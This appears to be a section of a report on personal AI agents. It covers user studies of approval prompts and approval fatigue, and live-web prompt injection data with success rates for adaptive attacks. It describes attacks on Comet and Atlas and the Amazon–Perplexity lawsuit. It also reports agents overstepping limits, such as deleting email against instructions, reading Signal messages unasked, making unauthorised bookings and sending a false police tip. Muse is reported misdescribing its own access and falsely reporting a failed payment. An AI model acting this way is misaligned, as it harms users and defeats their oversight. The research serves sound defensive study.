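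Results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. StakeBench counts a biased product choice, even if the user is content with the purchase. Anthropic's comparison with rival models counts irreversible harms such as stolen data and lost money. An agent could therefore be easy to steer towards a brand of coffee and still refuse to send a tax return to a stranger.

The method of judging success also limits how small a rate testers can measure. StakeBench used GPT-5 to decide whether each attack had worked, and its decisions matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time. That is good enough to distinguish a rate of 42% from one of 69%, but far too unreliable for comparing 0.2% and 0.5%, because the judge's mistakes could outnumber the successful attacks. For such low rates, testers need a more reliable check, such as a program that looks in the test account to see whether the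 money has moved.

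## Whether users can supervise an agent by approving its actions

When an attack gets past the model and the software around it, the user may still refuse to approve the harmful action. Refusing can also stop an agent from doing more than it was asked to do. In both cases, the user has to recognise from the description on the screen that the action is wrong.

### The two jobs of an approval prompt

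An approval prompt is meant to give the user a chance to stop an action, but it can record her agreement without giving her a real chance to stop it.

Suppose the agent with the forged plumber's invoice shows its user the plumber's name, the amount, $480, and a Confirm button before it pays. She is expecting a bill of about that size, so she confirms. The screen does not show that the account number came from a stranger's email. Nothing she can see looks wrong, so she has no real chance to stop the fraud. But the log shows that she approved the payment, which may matter if she asks her bank for the money back.

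A better approval screen would show where the account number came from and warn the user that she had never paid that account before. Actions with less obvious effects are harder to describe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming their users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed the agent's command but not what it would do to the files.

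The description may also be false if a deceived agent writes it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that several large developers and the UK AI Security Institute helped to design. In one successful attack, the agent carried out the harmful action while showing its user a harmless summary of her email. Software that fills in the approval prompt from the pending transaction would avoid this problem, though its designers would still have to choose which facts to show.

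### How often people notice a wrong action

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the study closest to everyday use of a personal agent. Its 113 participants, who lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond what the tasks required.

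One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 40% of the overreach:

| Action outside the assigned task | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
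| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

These approvals were not necessarily mistakes. Someone who approved the insurance may have read the prompt and decided to buy it, in which case the prompt worked. The money and messages were also imaginary, so participants had little reason to be careful. But about a third of them let the assistant read bank records or private messages that it did not need, even though the prompts stated plainly what it was about to do. Yan also tested two other ways of giving permission. Participants reported a strong sense of control with all three methods, although one method blocked much less overreach than the others, so users' sense of control is poor evidence that they are safe.

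People do worse when an attacker has manipulated the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each person worked through three of nine scenarios, such as answering email or choosing a job candidate, and then said whether anything had seemed unusual. The researchers counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing.

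Among people who saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every response and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output was suspicious. In the email scenario, the agent leaked private information in a reply and then deleted the evidence. The interrupting alert raised the share who noticed this only from 9.3% to 15%, probably because checking an email exchange takes more effort than glancing over a letter. Technical professionals did no better than other people. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took them as a sign that the system was well protected.

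The paper describes three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another, so its comparison between warnings is less reliable than its finding that most people missed the attacks. The participants also did not have to approve the harmful step itself. The experiment measured whether they noticed trouble while busy with something else, which is how people normally use an agent.

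Supervision helps in some settings. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied 22 people on web pages with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked in the company's favour. Participants either used the pages themselves or supervised OpenAI's Operator. When supervising, they avoided ten of the 16 types of trick more often, four equally often and two less often. With pre-ticked settings, the share who avoided the trick rose from 33% to 80%. These percentages come from few people, but the improvement is plausible because supervisors often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions.

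However, the supervisors paid less attention to the rest of the page. One said of a product the agent had clicked on, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent made its choices. An approval prompt has the same weakness because it leaves out the products the agent passed over.

### What happens as prompts multiply

Older computer security research found that people often disregard warnings they have seen many times. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents, approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

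The best measurements concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for approval, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 3% of requests were bad, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of them all. To measure attention, researchers have to plant bad requests and count how many users catch them.

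Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on user approval. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

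If users of personal agents did as badly, approval would reduce the harm from attacks that reach them by only about one-seventh. The figure may not carry over, however. The testers weren't risking projects of their own, and people about to spend their own money may check more carefully. A payment is also easier to understand than a line of code, though programmers have more practice at reading code than most people have at spotting forged invoices. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it would replace most prompts with auto mode. No published study appears to have measured how approval changes with the number of prompts from a consumer's personal agent.

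Extra checking does not always help either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded the gaze, physiological signals and actions of 36 people who used an agent for programming tasks. Participants often missed defects in the agent's work that produced no visible failure, while feeling highly confident. They did check the work, but their checks were too general to reveal the defects, and some misread evidence of a defect that was in front of them.

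Experienced users are more likely than new ones to let an agent act without approving each action. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News puts the figure at more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learnt to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of their attention than answering every prompt. The rates do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

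In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had turned off prompts by switching on automatic approval. That figure doesn't measure how risky the setting is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, suggests that people adjust their attention as they work, depending on the risk and complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

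### What consumers say they want

Survey results vary widely on how much people would let an agent do without asking. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 American consumers in January and found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision in any lower-stakes category. But ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported in August that 69% of more than 2,000 Americans surveyed by the marketing agency Croud would let AI buy something without asking them to approve the individual transaction.

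The wording may explain much of the gap. A person can refuse to let AI decide what she buys but still be happy for it to reorder her usual washing powder without asking. Croud's question covers both cases, and a respondent can answer yes if she finds even one purchase acceptable.

Other surveys fall in between. Radial, a logistics company, found that 53% of consumers would require approval before any purchase, according to Chain Store Age. Only 6% had ever ordered through an AI assistant, so most respondents were guessing how they would behave. In a survey by the advertising company RTB House, reported by Retail Dive, 42% of American millennials would let an agent spend within a $250 budget if they could return the item within seven days. Without the right to return it, the share fell to about a third.

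Answers also differ widely between surveys from the same sponsor. Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to retailers, reported in late 2025 that 70% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with an agent making purchases, according to Ynetnews' *Most online shoppers now use AI, raising new fraud risks for retailers*. In Riskified's early 2026 survey, 55% of the 2,000 American and British respondents were uncomfortable with the idea. Opinion may have changed that much within months, but differences in the samples or questions could also explain the gap.

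There is more agreement about responsibility. Vaughn reports in Forkast that 50.8% of respondents to Riskified's 2026 survey expected the AI platform to be liable when an agent goes wrong. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* also reports that consumers expect the platform to answer for a mistaken purchase, though they are not confident that anyone would protect them. Among Americans likely to use shopping agents, YouGov found no consensus on who should be responsible for an unwanted purchase, but the AI company was the most common choice. However, a user who clicks Confirm creates evidence that they, rather than the AI company, are responsible.

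### Keeping prompts for the actions that matter

Developers can answer that approval fatigue is a reason to ask less often. If the agent asks only before it spends money or sends a message, prompts will be rare enough for people to read them. Operator worked this way, and Tang and colleagues saw participants almost always examine the agent's work when it asked them to confirm an order. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many of those plans over taste rather than danger, but they have presumably looked at the plans they send back.

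Yan's experiment offers less support for reducing the number of prompts. A second group of 44 people received prompts only for actions that an AI model selected. They saw ten prompts instead of 18, including one for every overreach action, but approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the group prompted for every action. Sessions averaged only about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, so neither group had much time to tire, and fewer prompts might help more over a month.

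Someone or something also has to decide which actions need the user's approval. Yan built software that used each tool's description to sort an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation of a rule forbidding one kind of action, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered, and a user would not hear about the actions it missed. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the share missed to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. The test included many deliberately difficult cases, so the error rates may be lower in ordinary use.

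Deciding which actions count as consequential is also difficult. A rule that requires approval only for purchases and outgoing messages would let an agent read private messages without asking, and about half of Yan's participants refused to allow that when the assistant asked them.

### When the user is away

Developers sell personal agents partly on the promise that they will work for hours unattended. Suppose a user asks her agent to arrange a family holiday, and while she sleeps it finds a good fare that it needs approval to buy. It can wait and perhaps lose the fare, or it can treat her original request as approval and buy the tickets. If it waits, she keeps control but loses much of the benefit of having it work overnight.

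She could set rules in advance, for example allowing any fare below $900. People seem reluctant to do this. In a third group, Yan had 35 people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An agent with that rule has to stop if its user is asleep. When the assistant did ask, this group approved 67% of the overreach, more than either of the other groups, so the "ask" rules gave them little protection. The groups are not strictly comparable, because these participants saw only the prompts their own rules had called for.

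In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow each action, would replace user approval as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In the supporting data, which come from Claude Code, auto mode was much more reliable than a tired tester but still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In Claude Code, the agent goes back to asking for approval if auto mode blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. Those requests will wait if the user is away, and they are likely to include the hardest decisions.

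A user may return in the morning to several approval requests that depend on steps she never saw. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked a computer-use agent's work from a record of its actions. The difficulties included assumptions built into the agent's work and users changing their minds about what counted as correct. No published experiment appears to have tested how well people who have been away for hours catch a harmful request from a personal agent connected to their own accounts.

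Another option is to delay actions so that the user can cancel them. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, with the chance to undo them afterwards. If the user is asleep, the delay would have to last until morning. That would work for an email that can wait or an order the shop has not yet shipped, but not for a cheap fare that may be gone by then. The user also can't undo the disclosure of a private document once a stranger has received it.

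## What has happened on the live web and in use

Measuring how often agents encounter attacks in use requires records of the pages they read, which few people outside the developers have. In October 2026, researchers from two universities and Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, published a large dataset drawn from such records.

### Injections that a working agent has read

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, began with pages that a deployed browser agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. They kept all of the about 603,000 pages that an AI classifier had flagged as suspicious, and added a daily sample of up to 3,000 pages that matched a list of 25 text patterns. After they removed duplicates, almost 1.1 million candidates remained.

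Three AI models then judged each candidate twice. The researchers kept a page only if at least four of the six votes were that it contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. This left 58,036 pages (5.3%), so most of the classifier's alarms were probably false.

The researchers replaced names, brands and other private details on these pages with fictional ones, but left the injections unchanged. After discarding pages that failed quality checks, they had 32,187 with injections from live websites. They added 6,488 from an earlier benchmark and paired every page with a clean copy. The attackers' aims across the whole set were as follows:

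| Attacker's aim | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent take an unauthorised action | 16,707 | 43% |
| Disrupt the user's task | 12,995 | 34% |
| Extract data | 6,887 | 18% |
| Spread misinformation | 1,209 | 3% |
| Make a lasting change to the agent or its settings | 734 | 2% |
| Spread the injection further | 143 | 0.4% |

"Unauthorised action" is a broad label, and the table does not show how many attackers wanted money. The locations of the injections suggest that few were aimed directly at a payment. Of the 32,187 live pages, 36% were news articles or blogs, 17% were shared documents and 15% were forums. Only 651 were emails and 69 were checkout pages. However, these figures also depend on which pages the agent visited, since an agent that rarely opens a mailbox will rarely find an injection there.

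The number of distinct injections fell from a peak of 13,500 in the last quarter of 2025 to 3,761 in the third quarter of 2026. These totals depend on how much people used the agent and how the researchers sampled its pages, so the drop does not prove that attackers lost interest. New combinations of technique, location and aim appeared in every quarter.

Most of these injections fail against current models if nobody changes them. Chen and colleagues ran 1,024 tasks in a simulated workspace, first with the original injection and then with an automated attacker that revised it after each failure, up to a total of 64 attempts. These are the results for four of the seven models they attacked:

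| Model | Original injection succeeded | Succeeded within 64 attempts | Succeeded within 64 attempts when the attack had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The last column covers goals such as altering a file or sending a message, rather than distorting the agent's answer. The gap between the first two columns suggests that users are safe at present in large part because attackers make little effort. Someone who plants text on a public page usually writes it for any agent that might read it and never learns whether it worked. An attacker who could practise on a particular agent would do much better. These tests covered models rather than finished products, whose other safeguards might stop some of the attacks.

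Filtering out hostile pages before the agent reads them is difficult. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall detection score of the general-purpose models, but it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. The researchers trained a small detector that outperformed both. It performed best when reading a page's HTML code, wrongly flagging 1.35% of clean pages.

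Even at that rate, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If 1 page in 10,000 contains an injection, an agent that reads 10,000 pages will get about 135 false alarms and at most one real one. The detector can also fail against a persistent attacker. When the researchers put it in front of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it blocked 95% of the original injections, but after 64 attempts the attacker still succeeded in 84% of tasks, compared with 94% without the detector. The detector also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 98% to 91%.

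A model may also follow an attack that it can recognise. In about three-quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had identified it as an attack in a separate test. Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 16% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, such as adopting a requested tone, so these figures are not attack success rates. They are still a reason not to treat a model's ability to spot attacks as evidence that it will resist them.

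### Surveys of the public web

Other researchers have looked for injections across the web, whether or not an agent ever read them. In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a study of Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, had Gemini judge the purpose of each match, and checked the results by hand.

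Most of the initial matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it. A security company's report on injections begins with a note that tells AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands in it. A simple search could count that note as an attack.

The genuine injections were mostly crude. Some were pranks meant to change an assistant's tone, while others were meant to make it promote a business or leave the site alone. One was designed to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few were meant to steal data, and several to delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

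Google also found 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 one. It did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The archive omits most social media and anything behind a login, so the study could not cover private email, where a personal agent does much of its reading. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published a similar study the same week.

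A month earlier, *Fooling AI Agents* had drawn a more alarming conclusion from similar material. The report, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes injections as "actively weaponized" and identifies 22 techniques for building or hiding them. One page had 24 injections, all intended to persuade an automated reviewer to approve an advertisement for "military glasses" that included a fake discount and invented customer comments. Another site contained code meant to make agents sign their users up for a paid plan.

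The two reports disagree mainly about how to rate an attack that nobody has seen succeed. Unit 42 ranks severity by what the attacker intended, so a hidden instruction for an agent to delete its database counts as critical. Google treats similar commands as probable experiments or pranks because they are too simple to work. Unit 42 also says it knows of no confirmed case of an attack like the one on the ad reviewer succeeding against a system in use. Its ranking helps in deciding what to defend against, but it does not measure how much harm has occurred. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against these attacks.

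### From hostile pages to harmed users

A count of hostile pages is only one part of the risk to users. The expected number of successful attacks is:

pages read × share of those pages with an injection × attack success rate

Google and Unit 42 counted web pages that contain injections, but an injection harms nobody if no agent visits the page. BrowseSafe++ comes closer to measuring how often agents encounter injections, because an agent had read every one of its live pages. But the paper does not give the total number of pages the agent read, so nobody can calculate what share contained injections.

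The 58,036 confirmed pages amount to about 150 a day. If the agent read a million pages a day, about 1 in 6,700 contained an injection. If it read 100 million, about 1 in 670,000 did. Unchanged injections succeeded between 0.49% and 4.00% of the time across the seven models, so 150 attacks would produce between one and six successes a day.

The true number could be much higher. The researchers removed duplicates, so a hostile page that a thousand users' agents read would count only once. They also took only a sample of the pages that matched the text patterns, and both of their filters will have missed some attacks. But a successful injection doesn't always harm the user, who may lose nothing when an agent repeats an advertiser's slogan in a summary. To measure harm, researchers would have to trace each successful attack to its effect on the user's accounts, which no published study appears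 to have done.

### Demonstrated attacks on products

Most of the known attacks on commercial browser agents are demonstrations. In the best-known one, published in August 2025, the browser company Brave hid instructions on a Reddit page and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet followed the instructions, went into the user's email and gave away enough information for an attacker to take over the user's Perplexity account.

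Brave had reported the flaw to Perplexity in July and found the first repair incomplete. After publishing its account, Brave said the flaw was still not fully fixed. Brave makes a rival browser, so it had an interest in the result, but Perplexity's attempts to repair the flaw are good evidence that it was real. Brave did not report any victims.

LayerX, a company that sells browser security, claimed in October 2025 that ChatGPT Atlas had a flaw that let a malicious link plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they might influence the agent later. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the attack. The flaw may never have existed, or OpenAI may have tested a different version or setup. Until someone else reproduces the attack, LayerX's claim is weaker evidence than Brave's.

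Meta has also paid bug bounties to outsiders who found working attacks on Muse. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found* describes the September flaw but does not mention any criminal exploiting it.

*Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in October that members of the public could see sensitive Muse chat logs without any hacking skill.

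### Agents that went beyond their instructions

There is more first-hand evidence of overreach than of criminal attacks. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved, but it began deleting messages anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

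Yue published screenshots of the exchange. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but she thought her real one was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction when it did. The loss was real, although OpenClaw is an open-source program rather than a major developer's product. Her account also suggests that small pilots can miss failures that appear only when the task grows.

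The account of the Muse tester's exposed iCloud photos is much less detailed. Reuters devoted one sentence to the internal post about them, and Meta did not immediately respond to a request for comment on such incidents, according to The Straits Times. The report does not say whether anyone other than the tester saw the photos, or whether Meta fixed the cause.

Reuters investigated a later incident more thoroughly. A Meta employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She had not asked for this and did not remember giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that on Android phones Muse had permission by default to read notifications, which can contain the text of a message.

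The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reports that Reuters then repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When they asked Muse to read Signal messages, it did so on an Android phone and an Apple laptop without using Meta's connector system. On the laptop it used screenshots and Apple's tools for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same request.

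Muse read text that was already visible on the device and did not break Signal's encryption. Meta says Muse can reach other apps only through permissions the user has granted. Even if that is true, users can still be surprised, because someone who allows an app to see notifications may expect it to use them for reminders, not to read private conversations. The episode also exposes a gap in Meta's safety argument, which relies on users choosing the apps they connect, since Muse read the employee's Signal messages even though she had never connected Signal.

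Apple responded by restricting how apps can use its accessibility tools on Macs and adding permissions designed for agents. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that the change appeared on 16 November in a test version of the operating system and that permissions users had already granted would stay in effect, so people who installed Muse before the change may still need to withdraw its access themselves. Google said it was considering changes to Android.

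A similar dispute is still unresolved. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., had installed Muse on an iPhone and a Mac. On 19 September, Muse suggested an article based on a private conversation between him and a podcast co-host, although he had not allowed it to read his messages. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that when he asked how it knew about the conversation, Muse replied that it had seen only incoming notifications.

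Aten then looked at the message database on his Mac and found that Muse's synchronisation had reached row 187,462. The row number is a position in the database, so it does not show how many messages Muse copied. But such a high number is hard to explain if Muse had read only a few notifications.

Meta replied that Muse can read the database only if the user grants full disk access and also turns on a connector for messages. According to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* (2026), a Meta executive conceded that Muse had described its access incorrectly, but the company did not admit any unauthorised access. Aten maintains that disk access was off. He may have forgotten an earlier permission or misread the database, or Muse may have a fault. Only a repeat of the incident or an independent examination of the computer could settle the question.

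The false explanation is a problem whatever caused it. Users who want to know what an agent has read are likely to ask it, and Muse's wrong answer made its access sound more limited than it was. Meta's activity record should be more reliable than the model's account of itself, if the record includes this kind of access.

Overreach can also affect people who never chose to use an agent. Anthropic has reported that agents it was testing submitted forms to government websites and sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. The officials who received the forms and the tip had no user agreement with Anthropic and no settings to change. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the incident involving Australia's Medicare were not part of these consumer products.

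### Errors that cost money

An agent can also carry out its user's request badly. In September, a reporter for The Information asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, and described the result in *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a machine-written summary of his article, Muse told him that the payment had failed and that his card had not been charged, although the money had gone through. After he sent a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number, but it had made two bookings. Hotel staff cancelled one of the rooms, so he avoided a second bill.

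Nobody had attacked Muse, and the reporter had wanted a room. An approval prompt before each payment might have stopped the second booking, but only if it had shown that the first had succeeded. If Muse was relying on its own error message, the prompt could have repeated the mistake.

Meta employees have described losses that nobody prevented. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026), citing an account in Ars Technica, reported that one employee wrote that Muse had mistakenly enrolled him in premium dog insurance at $888 a month instead of $200. One month at that rate would have cost him an extra $688. Another said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, which is overreach rather than error. Others lost money when they bought products for which, they reported, Muse had invented prices.

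Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI agent allegedly read private messages without permission* also mentions an allegation that Muse gave a buyer its user's address and completed a sale without approval. The buyer reportedly turned up at 9:15 in the evening. If the allegation is true, Muse could have put the user's safety at risk, which a refund would not repair.

In other cases it isn't clear whether anything leaked. In November, Muse interrupted a Meta employee's conversation about tides and fishing weather to give him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Muse told another employee, who had received an offer to contact the seller of a coffee table, that it had included details of a delivery "that doesn't seem to be yours".

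Either Meta had mixed up its users' private data, or Muse had invented these details, which alarmed people but disclosed nothing. Meta says that many of the messages were inventions and that it has fixed the problem. According to Infobae, a member of the Muse team traced them to instructions that push the agent to write to users between conversations. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right. In late September, another team member had described the fault behind a similar report as brief and resolved the same day, but the message about bank balances came more than a month later.

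These accounts are specific and come from people with no obvious reason to embarrass their employer. But they are internal posts that journalists have seen, and no bank, insurer or court has confirmed the losses. According to Infobae, Meta also says its employees use different versions of Muse from the public. Employees may therefore encounter faults that Meta removes before customers see them.

No public report appears to confirm that an ordinary customer lost money because a major developer's agent obeyed an attacker. Nor does any report appear to confirm, with evidence from someone other than the user, that a customer lost money through an agent's own mistake. The evidence should exist in most cases, since a card statement would show the payment and the agent's activity record would show what led to it. Developers hold many of these records and could publish the number of refunds and complaints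 without identifying anyone.

### Why cases do not add up to a rate

News reports don't show how often agents fail, because journalists write about the hotel room an agent booked twice and not the ones it booked correctly. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts about unwanted actions by Muse over roughly ten weeks. If 1,000 employees each gave it ten tasks a day for 70 days, two dozen incidents would be about 1 in every 29,000 tasks. If 100 employees each gave it one task a day, the rate would be about 1 in 290. The lower rate might be acceptable for booking restaurants, but the higher one would be alarming for an agent with access to a bank account. It is impossible to tell from the posts which rate is closer to the true one, and employees may have reported many other incidents that Reuters did not see.

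Retellings can also make a few incidents look like many. IBTimes UK and Infobae summarised the Reuters investigation, so their articles add no new cases involving bank balances or Signal messages. By the end of November, *Nothing To Be A-Muse-d About* (hrbrmstr, 2026) was using such stories in talking points for persuading relatives at family gatherings to give up Muse. One was that Muse had "spent money unasked".

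Most of the known cases also involve Muse, which has been available for longer than Dots or Claude Duet and has had far more publicity. Some of its developer's employees also pass internal posts to reporters. There may be few similar stories about Dots because it is safer, or because most of its potential users could not get it until December.

Users may fail to notice the most serious harm. The Meta employee discovered that Muse could read her Signal messages only because it reminded her to answer one. Aten found out because Muse suggested an article idea to him. If Muse had read the messages without revealing that it had, neither user would have had anything to report.

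A successful attack can be just as hard to see. When Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with their detector in place, 194 attacks made it change something it should not have. In 182 of them, the agent also completed its user's task.

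## Whether websites and banks must admit a customer's agent

A user may decide that an agent's convenience is worth the risk of failure, but the company that holds her account may disagree. She can give the agent her password, but the terms she accepted when she opened the account may forbid password sharing or automated tools. American courts have begun to consider whether the user's permission is enough without the company's, mainly in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

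### Amazon's case against Comet

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent, the Assistant, that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon complained mainly that the agent did this without identifying itself. According to the allegations reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of private accounts, and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got round it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

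Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as its user (Digital Watch, *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*). It also said that passwords stayed on users' own devices (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). In Perplexity's view, Amazon really wanted to protect its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it (quoted in The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

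On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. As JOLT Digest explains, the ruling distinguished the user's consent, which Perplexity had, from Amazon's authorisation, which it lost when Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond to cover its losses if the order proved mistaken. The judge refused because she had too little information to estimate those losses, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order before it took effect.

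### What the appeals court decided

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. Its decision depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes in detail:

1. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
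3. The servers send back navigation instructions, and the Assistant follows them in the user's browser.

On this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. The California law defines access more broadly but still requires a person who causes it, so that claim was also unlikely to succeed.

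The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The anti-hacking law carries criminal penalties, and Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent.

The decision does not give agents a right to enter websites. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the judges limited it to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the facts before them. They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. The ruling does not require Amazon to remove any technical barrier.

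It may also protect other products less than it protects Comet. Muse, Dots and Claude Duet can each use a browser in a data centre, where a computer run by the developer, not the user's own, contacts the shop. A court could decide that the developer is therefore the one gaining access, or that the user is still in charge because the agent acts at her request.

Earlier cases support both sides. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, cites a case about a service that stored customers' recordings of television programmes on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. But in 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a developer helps its users, and warns that nobody yet knows how much help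 the law allows.

He also asks what the decision means for users. If the shopper is the one who accesses the site, Amazon might have a legal claim against her. Websites need some power to refuse visitors so they can stop hostile ones. But if every site's terms were strictly enforceable, people would have to check them before using ordinary software.

### The dispute after August

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling relied on an account of what those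 servers do.

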